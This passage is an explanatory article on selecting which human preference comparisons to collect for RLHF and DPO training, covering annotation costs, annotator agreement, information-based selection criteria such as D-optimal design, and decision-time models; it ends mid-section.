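# Choosing which human comparisons to collect when training AI from preferences

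## How human comparisons train a model, and what they cost

AI developers often train models on human comparisons, in which an annotator, usually a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Training on comparisons is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, Anthropic used for early Claude models, and Meta used for Llama 2.

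Comparisons are useful where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but it can't easily check whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. People find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one themselves. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting preferences at all.

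Each comparison uses part of a labelling budget, which is the money, time or number of judgments a developer has for collecting feedback. Some comparisons teach a model a lot and others almost nothing, so it matters which ones the developer collects.

### From one judgment to a training update

Before annotators get involved, the model has usually been trained first to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The developer then samples two of the model's responses to a prompt and shows them to an annotator.

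*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example of a real comparison. An annotator saw two models' answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

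Each training record contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. It leaves out the annotator's reason for the choice, which might be a correct name, a longer answer or a polite caveat. Some developers ask annotators for more detail. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic still reduced the answer to a binary choice before training on it, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

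To learn from such a record, a developer needs a link between choices and scores. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the margin, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

With a margin of 0, e^0 is 1 and the formula gives 1/2, so an annotator is as likely to pick one response as the other. A pair with a margin near 0 is a near tie. With a margin of 2.4, e^(−2.4) is about 0.09, so the annotator picks the higher-scoring response with probability 1/1.09, or about 92%. Because only the difference counts, scores of 3.4 and 1.0 predict the same choices as scores of 102.4 and 100, so comparisons can't establish how good a response is in absolute terms, no matter how many are collected.

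The Bradley–Terry model makes the convenient but strong assumption that a single number can capture a response's helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. In its basic form, it also assumes that all annotators share the same scores. Lambert notes that real preferences drift over time, shift with how a question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Most work on selecting comparisons still uses the model.

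A reward model is the most direct use of the formula. The developer typically takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single score. Training then adjusts the scores so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the choices annotators actually made. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down, and the size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the two answers about South Africa start with equal scores, the push is 0.5. Once the margin reaches 2.4, another annotator who agrees adds a push of only 0.08, while one who disagrees adds a push of 0.92 in the other direction, about eleven times as large. Careless answers on settled pairs therefore do disproportionate damage. Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes responses to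 many prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developer also adds a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model that training started from (the reference model), because training on the score alone tends to produce responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same penalised objective but needs no separate reward model. For any set of scores, the ideal language model under that objective gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. It follows that a response's score equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses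 in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels in the margin, which can then be computed from the language model's new and reference probabilities. The developer can put this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on it directly. With β set to 1, a margin of 2.4 means that training has raised the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one about elevenfold. DPO is much simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when the main concern is getting the most from few comparisons.

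Under either method, comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Different models write differently and make different mistakes, so developers generally want judgments of responses from the current model or a closely related one. They therefore buy comparisons in rounds and retrain the model between rounds. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

### What a comparison costs

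Firms that buy and sell comparisons rarely publish prices. The most useful recent figure is Lambert's rough estimate that a single human preference in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. An AI judge, a language model that makes the comparison in a person's place, costs less than a cent. Another way to estimate the price of a human comparison is to use annotators' pay and the time each comparison takes.

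On 5 December 2026, the median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026), which draws on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. The median for coding work was a little higher, at $60, according to *AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026). Pay also varies widely by platform. *The AI Training Rate Card* (AITraining.jobs) lists platform medians from $12 to $160 an hour for English-language work, and from $24 to $300 for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents.

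Some experts can charge even more. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Experts already make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, and developers will probably need more of them as models improve.

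These are all advertised rates, and AITraining.jobs may earn a commission when people sign up through its links, so annotators could earn less. The rates also cover all AI training work, including writing and testing, and nobody seems to publish a separate rate for comparisons.

The time per comparison varies even more than the pay, partly because some pairs are harder to decide than others. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people comparing artworks took about 8 to 14 seconds per pair. Annotators for *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of very long video, took a median of 7 to 11 minutes per pair, even with the differences between the two answers underlined.

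*PlaylistEval* is also a rare case where the full cost is public. Three annotators judged each of 152 pairs, for a total of 456 judgments. The work took 87 hours at an average of $8.23 an hour and cost about $716, or $1.57 a judgment and $4.71 a pair. At the median rate of $50 an hour, the same work would have cost $4,350, or nearly $29 a pair.

The table multiplies some of these hourly rates by three decision times. It counts pay alone.

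| Hourly rate | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 (lowest platform median, English-language work) | $0.03 | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| $50 (median, all AI training work) | $0.14 | $1.67 | $8.33 |
| $170 (physicist) | $0.47 | $5.67 | $28.33 |
| $400 (civil rights attorney) | $1.11 | $13.33 | $66.67 |

Lambert's range of $1 to $10 would pay for roughly 1 to 12 minutes of work at the median rate. That seems plausible for reading two substantial responses with some care, but the true times are probably shorter because the price also covers the data company's overheads and profit.

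Developers usually buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $1 to $10 each, that covers roughly 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons before any are discarded. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still agreeing on what counts as good work. Annotator availability is also a limit, since buyers have to book annotators for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

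What the large developers pay isn't public, so these estimates can't be checked against it. Even fairly open projects don't disclose pay. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an open dataset from NVIDIA, lists the project, the skills required and regional living costs as factors in what the labelling company Scale AI pays, but gives no amount. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it.

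In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that the industry's total data labelling cost in 2024 was about 3.1 times the marginal compute cost of training that year's top models. I would not rely on the exact ratio.

It compares labelling companies' revenue from every kind of labelled data with the cost of compute for a handful of models, but it does suggest that human data is a major expense for the industry.

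### How often annotators agree

Two annotators who see the same pair often choose differently. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) put typical agreement between 60% and 75%, citing four earlier studies, compared with the 50% expected if annotators chose at random.

The Bradley–Terry model helps show how noisy these comparisons are. Suppose every pair had the same margin and annotators chose independently, each picking the higher-scoring response with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick that response or both pick the other, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 60% then implies a p of about 72% and a margin of roughly 1.0, while agreement of 75% implies a p of about 85% and a margin of roughly 1.8. Even at a margin of 2.4, two annotators would agree only about 85% of the time.

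Real pairs vary in margin, and some disagreement between annotators isn't noise. Annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring those differences can bias the reward model. The basic Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish a mistake from a sincere difference of opinion.

Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs the annotators see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators agreed 95% of the time on which of two captions better fitted the image, but in many of those pairs one caption was much better than the other. The *PlaylistEval* annotators scored 0.781 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and 93% of their individual judgments matched the answer that the benchmark's designers intended to win. High agreement can come from careful annotators or from easy pairs, so a developer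 can get it just by choosing easy pairs.

Researchers commonly deal with noise by asking several people to judge the same pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. If even those were far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. At $1 to $10 a judgment, three to five judgments cost $3 to $50 a pair, including the pairs that are dropped.

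If one annotator picks the higher-scoring response 72% of the time, the majority of three independent annotators picks it about 81% of the time. If one annotator picks it 85% of the time, the majority picks it about 94% of the time. In both cases, tripling the price adds about nine percentage points of reliability. The same money could pay for single judgments of three different pairs, and it isn't obvious that judging one pair three times is better.

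### More pairs than anyone can judge

Responses, by contrast, are cheap to generate. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, so ten thousand prompts make 1.2 million. Judging each pair once would cost $1.2 million at $1 per judgment and $12 million at $10, so the $500,000 contract would cover between 4% and 42% of them. Melo and colleagues describe selecting and labelling data as a bottleneck, especially at large scale.

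Someone therefore has to choose which pairs people judge. A procedure for choosing them is a selection rule, and the simplest is to pick at random. Random picking is easy and hard to get badly wrong, but the developer ends up paying for judgments on pairs where almost every annotator would give the same answer. Liu and colleagues instead treat selection as a problem of experimental design, in which a developer uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next and whom to ask.

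The developer first estimates how much the model would learn from a candidate comparison and weighs that against the time and effort of answering it. The developer then chooses the form of the question and which prompts and pairs to send to people. The developer also has to decide which comparisons an AI judge can make, check what the selection left out, and work out whether a larger budget would be worthwhile.

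## Estimating how much a comparison would teach

A developer must estimate a comparison's value before seeing the answer, so any estimate has to average over the answers an annotator might give. Researchers mainly use two measures. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer would let developers estimate the unknown parameters of a preference model. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a person's preferences from the answer. The two measures often give high scores to similar pairs, but they require different inputs and can be misleading in different ways.

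### Fisher information

To calculate either measure, the developer usually starts by describing each response with a list of numbers called features. A feature might stand for accuracy or politeness, but researchers usually take features from a language model's internal activations, where a single number rarely has a clear meaning. In the simplest setup, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer estimates the weights from the comparisons.

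Under the Bradley–Terry model, one answer contributes this much Fisher information:

p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

Here p is the chance that the annotator prefers the first response, and x lists the differences between the two responses' features. The factor p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the answer is. It peaks at 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and approaches 0 when everyone would answer alike. The outer product x xᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of differences, including each difference times itself. It measures how strongly the answer depends on each weight. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses the same formula for applications ranging from ability tests to DPO.

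With a single unknown weight, the outer product is just x². The table assumes that the weight's true value is 1.

| Feature difference | Chance of picking the higher-scoring response | p(1 − p) | Fisher information | Answers that equal 100 answers at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 | about 4,400 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 100 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.089 | about 500 |

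The nearly identical pair has the least predictable answer but is the least informative, because even a large change in the weight would barely change the odds. The lopsided pair is also uninformative, because annotators would give the same answer under almost any plausible weight. The most informative difference is about 2.4. The variance of any unbiased estimate is at least the reciprocal of the total information, so with 100 answers at a difference of 2.4, the standard error is at best about 0.15. With 100 answers at 0.2, it is at best 1.0, which is as large as the weight itself.

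The common advice to ask about near ties, which Stanford also gives, fits ability tests, where every question has a feature of the same size and only p(1 − p) varies. Pairs of responses vary in both, but a near tie can still teach a lot if the two responses differ in ways that cancel out. Suppose accuracy and politeness both have a weight of 1, and one response is a point more accurate and a point ruder than the other. The margin is 0, but the annotator's answer helps to show how they trade accuracy against politeness, though not whether the two together matter a lot or a little.

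But p depends on the weights the developer wants to learn. If the single weight in the table were 2.5 rather than 1, a difference of 2.4 would give a margin of 6 and information of only 0.014. A difference of 0.96 would give 0.070, five times as much. Developers who buy comparisons in rounds can improve their guess of the weights between rounds, but they have to choose the first batch with little evidence about them.

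### Information gain

Information gain starts from a set of hypotheses about what the person prefers, each with a probability, instead of one best guess. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none.

The direct way to calculate the gain is to take each candidate question, update the hypotheses for each possible answer, and see how far their entropy falls on average. With the 1.2 million pairs from the earlier example, that would take 2.4 million updates to choose one question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used a shortcut. An answer carries exactly as much information about the preferences as the preferences carry about the answer, so the same quantity equals:

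information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the preferences were known

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer under the model that the developer is fitting. The second term is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the model captured the person's preferences perfectly. Both are entropies of a two-way choice, so the developer can score every candidate pair after a single update.

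*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates why the second term matters with two questions. In question A, the person is equally likely to pick either option under every hypothesis. In question B, the person is almost certain to pick the first option under half the hypotheses and the second option under the other half. The learner can't predict either answer, so the first term is one bit for both questions. The second term is also one bit for question A, so the gain is zero. The second term is almost zero for question B, so the answer provides almost one bit and rules out half the hypotheses.

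Real annotators are noisier than that. If half the hypotheses implied a margin of 2.4 in one direction and the other half implied the same margin in the opposite direction, the gain would be about 0.59 bits. At the agreement rates of 60% to 75% from the previous section, the gain is only 0.15 to 0.40 bits, even for a question that splits the hypotheses perfectly. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses would then take at least about 25 to 67 well-chosen answers.

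Houlsby and colleagues point out that rules that use only the learner's uncertainty keep returning to points where the answers are mostly noise. Bıyık and colleagues, who worked on teaching robots, found the same flaw in volume removal, a popular rule that tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. A robot using it to learn how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could answer reliably. They proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal and the lowest under information gain. In simulations, their robots learned faster with information gain, and users found its questions easier.

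Information gain is hard to use for language models mainly because it requires a believable spread of hypotheses about the weights, and ordinary training produces only one set of weights. A common shortcut is to assume that uncertainty about the weights is bell-shaped and use Fisher information to estimate its width, so in practice information gain and Fisher information often share the same weaknesses.

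### From one comparison to a portfolio

A developer buys thousands of comparisons at once, and the best set isn't just the ones with the highest individual scores, because two comparisons that teach the same thing are worth less together than the sum of their scores.

D-optimal design deals with this by adding up the information from all the comparisons in a set and choosing the set whose total has the largest determinant. That minimises the volume of the region of weights that remain plausible after the answers come in. Adding one more comparison raises the logarithm of the determinant by

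log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀCx)

where C is the covariance matrix that describes the current uncertainty about the weights. If that uncertainty is bell-shaped, this is about twice the information gain in natural units.

In the accuracy and politeness example, suppose the developer's guess for both weights is 1, with a variance of 4. The pair that trades a point of accuracy for a point of politeness adds 1.10, but a second copy of it adds only 0.51. A pair where one response is 1.2 points better on both features adds 0.63, so it is the better second choice, even though the trade-off pair was a much better first choice. A rule that scored every pair separately would choose the trade-off pair twice. According to *BatchBALD* (2019), users of the two-part information gain formula usually score items separately in this way and take the top-scoring ones as a batch.

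*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) ext​ends D-optimal design from single items to lists of answers. An annotator ranks all the answers to a question, and a list of two answers is an ordinary comparison. The paper's method, Dope, represents each question by the feature differences between every pair of its answers. It then sets the probability of sampling each question to maximise the determinant of the average information.

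They proved that the same probabilities also minimise the largest prediction variance across all the questions. This matters when only a few questions involve a feature that the rest don't. If one question in 2,000 involves a particular feature, a random baseline picks that question about once every 2,000 rounds, while Dope samples it far more often. The proof also shows that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, where d is the number of features. With 36 features, that limit is 666, however large the pool.

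The exact information in a ranking depends on the unknown weights, so for Dope, Mukherjee and colleagues replace the parts that depend on them with a constant lower bound. Dope therefore doesn't use p, and a developer can compute the whole design before anyone answers a question. The researchers also tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit for lists of two.

In a test on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset with several answers to each question, Dope needed 150 rounds to match what its closest rival achieved in 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 rounds where its rivals needed 1,000. The researchers simulated the preference feedback from the same kind of model they then fitted, so these tests show how well Dope works when that model is right. They didn't train a language model on the results.

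### Knowing a score or knowing the winner

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong objective. It reduces uncertainty about the weights everywhere, as does the related G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance. They say the goal in preference learning is to predict the winner of each pair correctly, so the width of the margin's confidence interval matters only insofar as it affects whether the interval includes zero.

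Suppose one pair has an estimated margin of 3, give or take 2, and another has an estimated margin of 0.3, give or take 0.8. A rule based on interval width would select the first pair, although its interval runs from 1 to 5 and the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated margin from the half-width of the interval. This gives −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so their rule selects the second pair, whose winner is still in doubt.

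The savings can be large in theory. They analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small margin ε and the rest have a margin of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width spreads its questions almost evenly and needs d/ε² answers, while their rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200.

They also propose a more elaborate method that works in rounds and drops pairs once their winners are clear. The leading term in the number of comparisons it needs is within a constant factor of the lowest possible if true margins are bounded. The factor is about 1.6 if margins never exceed 2.4, but about 51 if they can reach 6. The method's guarantee also requires the developer to collect a second set of answers for all the chosen pairs, because the confidence intervals are valid only for pairs chosen without looking at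 the answers used in the final fit.

On Anthropic's data, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model, collecting labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their simple rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early on and then stalled, which they attribute to its not using the labels. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated margin, started slowly and nearly caught up. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses, their rule again did best, but its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

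Uncertainty sampling did much worse in their synthetic test, which had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard pairs that all depended on the same direction in feature space. It used its comparisons on the hard pairs and learned too little about the other directions to settle many of the easy ones. Looking for near ties therefore works only when combined with some measure of how much the answers would teach.

The argument against D-optimal design is convincing if every wrong winner is equally bad, but that is a strange standard for training a language model. If the true margin between two responses is 0.01, annotators pick the higher-scoring one 50.25% of the time, and establishing the winner with 95% confidence takes more than 100,000 answers. Yet a reward model that ranked them backwards would do almost no harm. The size of the margin also matters in training because it determines how strongly the language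 model shifts towards the better response. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it.

### Choosing pairs for their effect on the trained model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead judge a choice of pairs by the model it produces. In their setting, a developer generates many responses with the reference model, chooses a batch of pairs before any human has judged one, and then trains with DPO. They measure how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one on DPO's penalised objective.

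Their criterion is to choose the pairs that minimise

tr(I Σ†)

The matrix Σ describes what the chosen comparisons cover. For each pair, the researchers calculate the gradient of the DPO margin with respect to the model's parameters and take its outer product with itself. They then average these products over the pairs to get Σ. In a model that is linear in its features, the gradient is the feature difference times the penalty strength β. Σ† is an inverse of Σ that leaves out directions no comparison could give information about. It is therefore large in directions that the chosen pairs barely cover, where the parameters will remain uncertain.

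The matrix I is also a Fisher information matrix, but for the language model's responses rather than the annotator's answers. It measures how much the distribution of responses changes when the parameters move in a given direction. In the linear case, it is the covariance of the features across the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product, so the criterion is the total uncertainty, with each direction weighted by how much it affects what the model writes.

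Suppose two independent directions have importances of 100 and 1, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. If the developer spends a share q of the budget on the important direction, the criterion equals 100/q + 1/(1 − q). D-optimal design ignores importance and splits the budget evenly, which gives 202. The best split is ten to one in favor of the important direction, which gives 121. Because the guaranteed gap is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, the developer would need about 67% more comparisons under an even split for the same guarantee.

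Han and colleagues prove two bounds to justify the criterion. With enough comparisons, the gap after DPO training is very likely to be at most a constant times tr(I Σ†)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. No other method of estimating the model from the same comparisons can get the average gap below β/2 times the average of tr(I Σ†)/n, with averages taken over a range of possible true preferences.

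The proof first shows that the gap equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between the trained model and the best one. Close to the best model, this divergence is roughly the squared error in the parameters, weighted by I. The size of that error depends on how well the comparisons cover each direction, which is why Σ† appears.

The bounds that the researchers call matching match only in how they depend on the budget and the choice of pairs. In the linear case, the constant in the upper bound includes the number of learnable directions and the inverse square of the smallest possible p(1 − p). If margins can reach 6, the inverse square alone is about 160,000. Ranking two similar designs by the criterion could therefore easily put the worse one first.

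Σ also leaves out the factor p(1 − p), as Dope does. In the single-weight table, this would make a feature difference of 6 look about six times as informative as a difference of 2.4, when it is only a fifth as informative. The omission is hard to avoid in the first round because DPO starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero and p is 1/2 for every pair. After collecting some answers, a developer could include the factor.

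The proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some setting of the parameters produces the best possible model exactly. Scores must be bounded and change smoothly with the parameters, the DPO loss must have a single best solution, and the chosen pairs must cover every learnable direction. The lower bound also assumes a well-behaved distribution of possible preferences.

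The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the responses to each prompt differ in every learnable direction. Strictly, this requires more responses per prompt than there are directions, but Han and colleagues' test on Anthropic's data had two responses per prompt and 128 features. They acknowledge that their conditions may hold only approximately for large models. The theorem is a good reason to try the criterion on a language model, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

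The ideal design also depends on the best model, which nobody knows yet. Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place and prove that this makes the design only slightly worse if the two models are close. In their simulations, the practical design did almost as well as the ideal one. Choosing responses that the reference model was most likely to write did poorly.

They then compared their design with two other methods on simulated data with 200 prompts, 16 responses per prompt and 12 features. Their design's gap was 4–44% smaller than Dope's, depending on the budget, and 58–61% smaller than that of ActiveDPO, which chooses pairs using the current language model's implied rewards. ActiveDPO is meant to update as answers arrive, but the test allowed it only one batch, so the comparison with Dope is more informative. The improvement over Dope would clearly be worth the trouble at 44%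 but might not be at 4%.

Their tests on language models used weaker baselines. In the first test, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, using 175 comparisons and measuring reward with a sentiment classifier. In one version they used the criterion to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts, and in the other they used it to choose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses to each prompt. In both versions, the trained model got a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model than with an arbitrary choice. The results cover 30 runs for choosing prompts and 80 for choosing responses, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

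The second test used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 existing comparisons from Anthropic's data. The researchers trained the model on a selected 50% or 60% of them, then had GPT-4.1 compare its responses with the ones annotators had preferred. The design beat an arbitrary selection of the same size at all three sampling temperatures. Each win rate came from 500 prompts, so its standard error is about two percentage points, and small differences at any one temperature mean little. Both selections also started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the whole training set, which a developer wouldn't have before buying the labels. Neither test included Dope or another serious rival, so the evidence for choosing this criterion over simpler designs still comes from simulation.

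### When the preference model or the features are wrong

All these methods use the preference model both to choose comparisons and to learn from them. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that a wrong model therefore harms both steps.

Missing features are the hardest problem to notice. Two answers to the question about South Africa's president might be identical except for the name. If the features capture style and topic but barely capture the name, the feature difference is close to zero and so is the Fisher information. Information gain is also close to zero, because every hypothesis uses the same features and so predicts a 50/50 answer. The developer therefore never collects the comparison that would have exposed the problem. Irrelevant features cause the opposite error. Information grows with the square of the feature difference,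 at least until the predicted margin gets large, so a response with odd formatting can look very informative even when annotators don't care about formatting. A developer might notice this error when a batch is full of strange responses.

A model can also include a relevant feature but assume the wrong relationship between that feature and the score. Suppose each extra 100 words adds one point to an answer's score up to 300 words, and further length adds nothing, but the model assumes a straight line. A comparison between answers of 100 and 1,100 words has a true margin of 2, so the model learns that 100 words are worth 0.2 points. For answers of 100 and 200 words, it then predicts that 55% of annotators will prefer the longer one, but the true figure is 73%. With a weight of 0.2, Fisher information is highest for answers that differ by about 1,200 words, so the selection rule keeps choosing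 pairs with very different lengths. The model fits those pairs well, and its error appears only on pairs with more ordinary differences.

Tang and colleagues split the resulting error into three parts: the error of the best model of the assumed form, the error from learning that model imperfectly, and a term for whether these two errors reinforce or offset each other. Expected information gain does not account for whether the chosen questions resemble those the model will face later. Tang and colleagues added a term for this resemblance and another that favours questions whose errors offset each other. In their experiments, this worked better than information gain alone.

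Disagreement between people causes a different problem for information gain. Suppose half the hypotheses give a 99% chance of one answer and half give a 99% chance of the other, while the real annotators are evenly split. The expected information gain is 0.92 bits. One annotator's answer, effectively a coin toss, makes the learner 99% confident in the matching half of the hypotheses. This reduces its uncertainty as predicted but teaches it nothing true about the group. The Bradley–Terry model also can't represent circular preferences, and *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that a group's average preferences can be circular even when no individual's are.

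One partial remedy for a wrong model is to assume more noise in the answers, so that no single answer moves the estimate too far. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) found that this reduced the bias from choosing questions with such a model. But a badly wrong model can still remove much of the advantage of a better method for choosing comparisons. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026), which is about choosing an AI model for each prompt, many of the methods performed about equally well after 1,000 rounds when the assumed preference model was badly wrong.

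A fall in the learner's uncertainty can't reveal any of these failures, because the learner calculates it with the model in doubt. To detect them, the developer needs answers on some randomly chosen pairs. If the model predicts 90% agreement on a group of those pairs and annotators agree 70% of the time, its values of p are wrong, and so are both measures. Asking several people about the same pair helps show whether the model assigns high certainty where people disagree. If pairs with almost no feature difference still get lopsided answers, the features are missing something annotators care about.

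## Weighing information against time and effort

The measures in the previous section count answers, but developers pay for the time it takes to give them. Some comparisons take seconds and others about ten minutes, so a highly informative comparison can still be a poor use of time. Part of that time is spent reading, and the rest depends on how hard the choice is. Choices tend to be hard when the two options are close in value or when each is better in a different way.

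### Why near ties are slow

Psychologists often explain the speed and consistency of simple choices with the drift-diffusion model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used it to study how a system should learn someone's preferences. In the model, a person first spends some time taking in the two options, which psychologists call non-decision time. The person then gathers evidence, which the model represents as a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in value between the options, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the first option if the total reaches a threshold a, and the second if it falls to −a. This gives two formulas:

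P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

expected decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is 0, the expected decision time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model gives the usual choice probabilities and also predicts decision time. Near ties take the longest and get the least consistent answers. If a near tie takes 10 seconds on average, a pair with a margin of 2.4 takes 6.9 seconds and a pair with a margin of 6 takes 3.3.

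The threshold represents caution. Suppose a hasty annotator picks the higher-scoring response 77% of the time. Doubling the threshold raises this to 92%, but the decision takes about three times as long. Three hasty annotators would need about the same decision time in total, but their majority would pick the higher-scoring response only 86% of the time. If the model is right, one careful judgment is better than a vote among three hasty annotators, and it also takes less reading time because only one person reads the responses. The vote does show whether people disagree, though.

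Li and colleagues tested whether a learner should seek out near ties to find a person's favourite option. In their first simulations, each method could ask 50 questions with no time limit, and the method that favoured near ties used the person's true preferences to identify them. It did better than a method that weighted all pairs equally, provided the preferences weren't too strong. The researchers then built more realistic simulations from three datasets of people's choices and response times. These limited total time, and the learner had to estimate which pairs were close. The near-tie method now made more mistakes than the equal-weight method. Because both conditions changed at once, it's unclear how much of the decline came from slow answers and how much from bad estimates of which pairs were close.

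### Why trade-offs are hard

Two pairs can have the same difference in value and still differ a lot in difficulty. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that the ease of a comparison depends on this ratio:

difference in total value / sum of the differences in value on each feature

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature. It falls towards 0 as the two options' advantages cancel out.

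One of their examples uses phone plans. Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. One alternative costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and another costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte. For a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, both alternatives save about $11.30 compared with plan Y. But the first alternative's monthly fee is only five cents higher, so its ratio is 0.99. The second's fee is $21.05 higher and its data charge is $32.35 lower, so its ratio is 0.21, and most people would need a calculator to see that it's cheaper than plan Y.

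Shubatt and Yang had people choose between plans like these for imaginary customers with known data use, so that every question had a right answer. Each participant made 50 choices, including 10 repeats. When one plan was better on nearly everything, people changed their answer on a repeat about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often, and they took longer, made more errors and felt less sure of their answers. All these patterns held when the researchers controlled for the difference in value, so they weren't just a result of near ties. In a much larger set of choices between lotteries, inconsistency rose from 16% to nearly 30%.

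This is a problem for the selection rules in the previous section. Suppose accuracy and politeness have equal weights. In one pair, the first response is 3 points more accurate than the second but 2 points ruder. In another pair, the first response is 1 point more accurate and equally polite. Both pairs have a margin of 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of annotators will pick the higher-scoring response in each. D-optimal design would usually favour the first pair because its feature differences are much larger. But the first pair's ratio is 0.2, compared with 1 for the second, so annotators would probably take longer over it and answer less consistently than the model predicts.

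The phone plans are a simplified case, since a response to a prompt doesn't come with a list of features and prices. I still expect the same pattern in language data. Weighing a correct but curt answer against a friendly one with a mistake takes an annotator more work than comparing the same answer with and without the mistake.

### What response times reveal

If hard choices are slow, a slow answer also gives a clue about how strong the preference was. Li and colleagues use a simple result from the drift-diffusion model:

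v / a = average choice / average decision time

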